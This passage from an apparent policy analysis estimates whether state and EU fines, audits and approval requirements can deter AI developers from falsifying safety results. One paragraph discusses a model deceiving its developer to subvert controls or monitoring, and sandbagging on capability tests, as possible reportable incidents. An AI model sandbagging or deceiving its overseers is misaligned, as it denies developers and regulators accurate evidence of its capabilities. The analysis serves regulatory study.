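The state laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. This exception protects honest companies whose tests turn out to be wrong, so it should lower the false-alarm rate. It also makes weak elicitation hard to punish, because the company's report of its test is accurate. The Attorney General would have to show that the report was still misleading, and that the company either knew this or was unreasonable to think otherwise. The Commission's power to fine companies for negligence and incomplete information seems better suited to this kind of gaming.

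The states also fine a company for breaking its own framework, but they let the company choose the thresholds. It can legally loosen a threshold if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. The safest course for a company worried about fines is to promise little. Higher fines would make companies more likely to keep their promises, but might also lead them to promise less.

The ban on false statements about catastrophic risk covers every developer of a frontier model, but the $1 million and $3 million fines apply only to large developers. A well-funded start-up with a powerful model and little revenue could therefore break the ban without risking those fines.

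Manipulation by the model itself might count as a "critical safety incident", which a developer must report within 15 days in California and 72 hours in the other two states. The definition includes a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. It excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it. A model that sandbagged on an ordinary capability test might fit the definition, though a lawyer could argue that underperforming doesn't subvert a control. In California the deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident, so a developer that doesn't look for sandbagging won't have to report it.

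For AI systems that it classes as high-risk, the EU AI Act punishes lying less severely than breaking the safety rules. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* lists a maximum fine of €7.5 million or 1 per cent of turnover for misinforming national authorities or the bodies that certify products. Breaching the safety duties can cost €15 million or 3 per cent. This resembles the American pollution laws that Harford criticised, under which falsifying records brought a smaller fine than exceeding the limit. Article 101 avoids the problem for general-purpose models by applying the same cap to both kinds of offence.

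### Auditors in Illinois and California

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). From 2028, each large developer must hire an auditor every year to check whether the developer has met the law's framework and reporting duties. The auditor gets unredacted documents and anything else reasonably necessary, though the company can require the auditor to read them on the premises and can restrict note-taking. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the company can't make the auditor's pay depend on the findings.

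That last rule prevents only the crudest form of influence. The developer still chooses the auditor, pays it and decides whether to hire it again. Gujarat's original system had the same weakness, although it limited how long an auditor could stay with a plant. Illinois has no such limit and no equivalent of the re-checks that exposed false reports in Gujarat. The law sets fines for developers but none for an auditor that signs a false report.

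The audit checks whether a company follows its own framework, so a company with a lax framework can pass. The audit could still reveal that the company skipped a test it had promised to run. The company has to publish the auditor's report within 30 days, with redactions for trade secrets and security.

California has done almost the reverse. Its Senate Bill 813, signed in September 2026 and reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), creates a system for approving expert auditors but doesn't require anyone to hire one. By 2028 a state agency must write the criteria for approval and the procedures for withdrawing it, taking account of misrepresentations in audit reports and conflicts of interest. Assembly Bill 1405, signed with it, sets up a state registry of AI auditors, CIO Dive reports.

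An auditor approved in California would have a reputation and a licence to lose, which could make its Illinois audits more reliable, but developers might prefer a more lenient auditor. SB 813 gives developers some reason to want a favourable audit, because a court may consider it if someone sues over harm the model caused, though it doesn't settle the case. However, a lenient auditor can also provide a favourable audit.

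Employees are another source of evidence. California and Illinois forbid developers from retaliating against staff who report a violation, if those staff are responsible for managing serious risks. Large developers must also give them an anonymous way to report internally. In California, once an employee shows that reporting contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove it would have dismissed them anyway. Neither state pays a bounty for reports. California's legislators removed contractors from the protections before passing the bill, so someone who tests models under contract may have less protection than permanent staff. New York's act has no whistleblower section.

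None of this shows how likely manipulation is to be detected. New York's fines start in 2027 and Illinois's audits in 2028. California will begin publishing yearly summaries of incidents and employee reports in 2027, but they will be anonymised and cover only cases that someone reported.

### What is a month worth?

In a hypothetical case, a company has yearly revenue of $40 billion and a new model that will add 10 per cent to it. By falsifying a safety result, the company can release the model a month early, which brings in about $0.33 billion in extra revenue.

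The maximum European fine would be $1.2 billion. By Becker's rule, cheating stops paying once the detection probability passes

0.33 / 1.2 ≈ 0.28.

A fine capped at $1 million would not deter this company at any probability of detection, because even a certain fine would take only 0.3 per cent of the gain. First-violation fines from all three states together would take less than 1 per cent. If California could treat one deception as many separate violations, it would need to prove more than 330 of them for the fines to match the gain. The earlier caps of $10 million would not have deterred the company either, so lowering them made no difference to a decision of this size.

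The company's size doesn't affect the European result, because the gain and the maximum fine are both proportional to revenue. If the model adds a share *u* to revenue and cheating saves *m* months, the break-even probability is

*u* × *m* / 0.36.

| Time saved by cheating | Model adds 5% to revenue | Adds 10% | Adds 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| 3 months | 0.42 | 0.83 | no probability suffices |
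| 6 months | 0.83 | no probability suffices | no probability suffices |

For a model that adds 10 per cent, the fine can't deter cheating that saves more than 3.6 months. It might therefore deter a developer tempted to skip a few weeks of testing, but not one whose honest test result would mean a long pause. Karnofsky feared that kind of pause when he described the pressure to conclude that capabilities are absent.

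These figures count all the extra revenue as gain. If half of it is spent on running the model, the break-even probability for a one-month head start falls to 0.14. Company growth would lower the probability further, assuming the maximum fine is based on turnover in the year before the Commission's decision. A company that had doubled its turnover by then would face a maximum fine twice as large.

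However, the Commission might not impose the maximum fine. It has to keep the fine proportionate, and the EU's Court of Justice can reduce, cancel or increase it. In the illustration, a fine below 0.83 per cent of turnover would be less than the gain, so the company would cheat even if it expected to be caught.

The required detection probability of 0.28 would also be hard to achieve. In the earlier illustration of audits with limited access and few resulting fines, a cheating developer had less than a 6 per cent chance of being fined. At that rate, the expected European fine is about $68 million, a fifth of the gain from cheating. False alarms would raise the required probability further.

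The state fines probably deter missing reports better than false ones. Anybody can see whether a company has published a framework, so detection is nearly certain, and the document costs little to write compared with a $1 million fine. An audit costs more. Brundage and colleagues put the price of an AAL-2 audit at $1 million or above, which is about what Illinois can fine a company for skipping its first one. Skipping another could bring a $3 million fine. The fines therefore give a large developer good reason to file every document on time, but much less reason to make sure the contents are true.

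### Losses beyond the fine

The fine may be the smallest part of what a caught company loses. Most of Volkswagen's American bill came from settlements, not penalties.

Losing access to a market would be the largest penalty. Article 93 of the AI Act lets the Commission ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and it can fine a developer that ignores the request. If a quarter of the company's revenue came from Europe and depended on the model, three months off the market would cost $2.5 billion. Adding that loss to the maximum fine lowers the break-even probability from 0.28 to 0.09. New York and Illinois forbid a large developer to operate without a current disclosure statement, but the penalty for doing so is $1,000 a day plus any unpaid fees.

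The expected cost of lawsuits is harder to estimate. The New York and Illinois acts don't let private parties sue over violations, as Wilson Sonsini notes. California's act has no such express bar and lets employees sue over retaliation, but only the Attorney General can seek its civil penalties. All three leave other laws in place, so people harmed by a model could still sue for damages under ordinary law, and investors might sue if a false safety report had misled them. These claims would usually require an injury or a fall in the share price, and a falsified test that led to no accident might never produce either.

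Reputation could matter more than any state fine. If the company is worth ten times its revenue, a 1 per cent fall in its value would cost its owners $4 billion, and a detection probability of about 0.08 would be enough to deter cheating. But that fall depends on whether customers and investors care about the cheating. European car buyers as a group gained from gamed fuel ratings, and an AI company's customers may likewise be glad they got a better model a month sooner.

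The state acts penalize companies, so an executive who approves a false report doesn't personally risk the $1 million penalty. The executive may also earn a bonus from an early release and leave before anyone discovers the problem, so even a $4 billion loss to the company may have little effect on the decision. General fraud law may still apply to individuals, as it did at Volkswagen.

### When a developer can refuse to join

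A developer can avoid the European fine only by leaving Europe, and few would. If an honest company with the same revenue had a 5 per cent chance of being wrongly fined the maximum, its expected loss would be $60 million, compared with European sales of $10 billion a year.

An international agreement or a voluntary accord has to attract its members first. Here too, larger fines deter cheats but can keep away honest developers that fear a false alarm. Let *d* be a cheating member's chance of being fined and *a* an honest member's chance. The fine then has to satisfy

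gain from cheating / (*d* − *a*) < fine < (benefit of joining − cost of compliance) / *a*.

Members cheat below this range, and honest developers stay out above it. Suppose compliance costs a developer $0.2 billion and joining is worth $0.4 billion to it, perhaps because its competitors accept the same limits. A member gains $0.33 billion more by cheating than by complying.

| Cheat's chance of a fine | Honest member's chance | Fine needed to deter cheating | Fine that keeps honest developers out |
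|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.05 | $1.3 billion | $4.0 billion |
| 0.30 | 0.10 | $1.7 billion | $2.0 billion |
| 0.30 | 0.15 | $2.2 billion | $1.3 billion |
| 0.60 | 0.15 | $0.7 billion | $1.3 billion |

No fine works in the third row, because a fine large enough to stop cheating also drives honest developers away. Doubling the chance of catching a cheat solves this, even if the false-alarm rate stays the same.

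The benefit of joining also depends on how many other developers have joined. Suppose joining is worth $0.5 billion when the agreement covers all the leading developers, and that this value falls in proportion to coverage. The table then describes an agreement that covers 80 per cent of them. If only half of them join, joining is worth $0.25 billion. Even with the error rates in the first row, an honest developer would then refuse to join if the fine were above $1 billion, but deterring cheats would still take a fine of $1.3 billion. The agreement can't work until it covers about 53 per cent of the leading developers.

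An agreement could start with small fines and raise them as it grows, but its early members would have little reason to be honest. Governments could instead make joining more valuable, for instance by buying AI services only from members. They could also require developers to join, which would turn the agreement into a law that developers could avoid only by moving elsewhere.

### Having to come back for approval

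None of the laws above requires a developer to get approval before releasing a general-purpose model. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal modelled on how American regulators certify aircraft designs, would require approval twice. A developer would need permission to start training a model that uses more than a set amount of compute. During training, the developer and the regulator would agree on requirements and the experiments to test them, and the developer could release the model only after it passed. The proposal recommends considering such approvals in any system of AI regulation, partly because they promote compliance.

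Present rules might deter manipulation partly because a developer releases new models regularly and would need the regulator's cooperation each time. In the illustration, delaying the company's next model by six months would cost it $2 billion, assuming that model also adds 10 per cent to revenue. This loss is more than the maximum European fine, and the regulator doesn't have to collect it. The threat of delay alone would deter the one-month cheat at a detection probability of 0.17, or 0.10 in combination with the fine.

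Volkswagen's case supports this argument but also shows its limits. The company needed new certificates for each model year. According to the EPA's violation notice, it admitted to using a defeat device only after regulators made clear that they would not certify its 2016 diesels without an adequate explanation of their emissions. More than a year of questions had not produced an admission. But regulators can make such a threat only when they already suspect a company. The need to return every year had not deterred Volkswagen from using falsified results to win certificates since the 2009 model year.

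Developers also have more to gain from a false test result when failing keeps a model off the market than when the law only requires them to publish the result. *Certified Safe* points out that American commercial aviation had only two deaths between 2010 and the paper's publication, with more than ten million flights a year. But engineers know far more about testing a wing than anyone knows about testing an AI model for dangerous abilities. If the tests were as error-prone as those in the sandbagging contest, a regulator that delayed every suspected cheat by six months would impose the same $2 billion loss on many honest developers.

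Refusing to approve a model also doesn't stop its developer from using it privately. *Certified Safe* lists unapproved deployment, including inside the company, among the main challenges for its scheme. A developer could use an unapproved model for its own research and still get much of the benefit. An aircraft maker can't do the same with a plane that fails certification, because it earns its money by selling planes.
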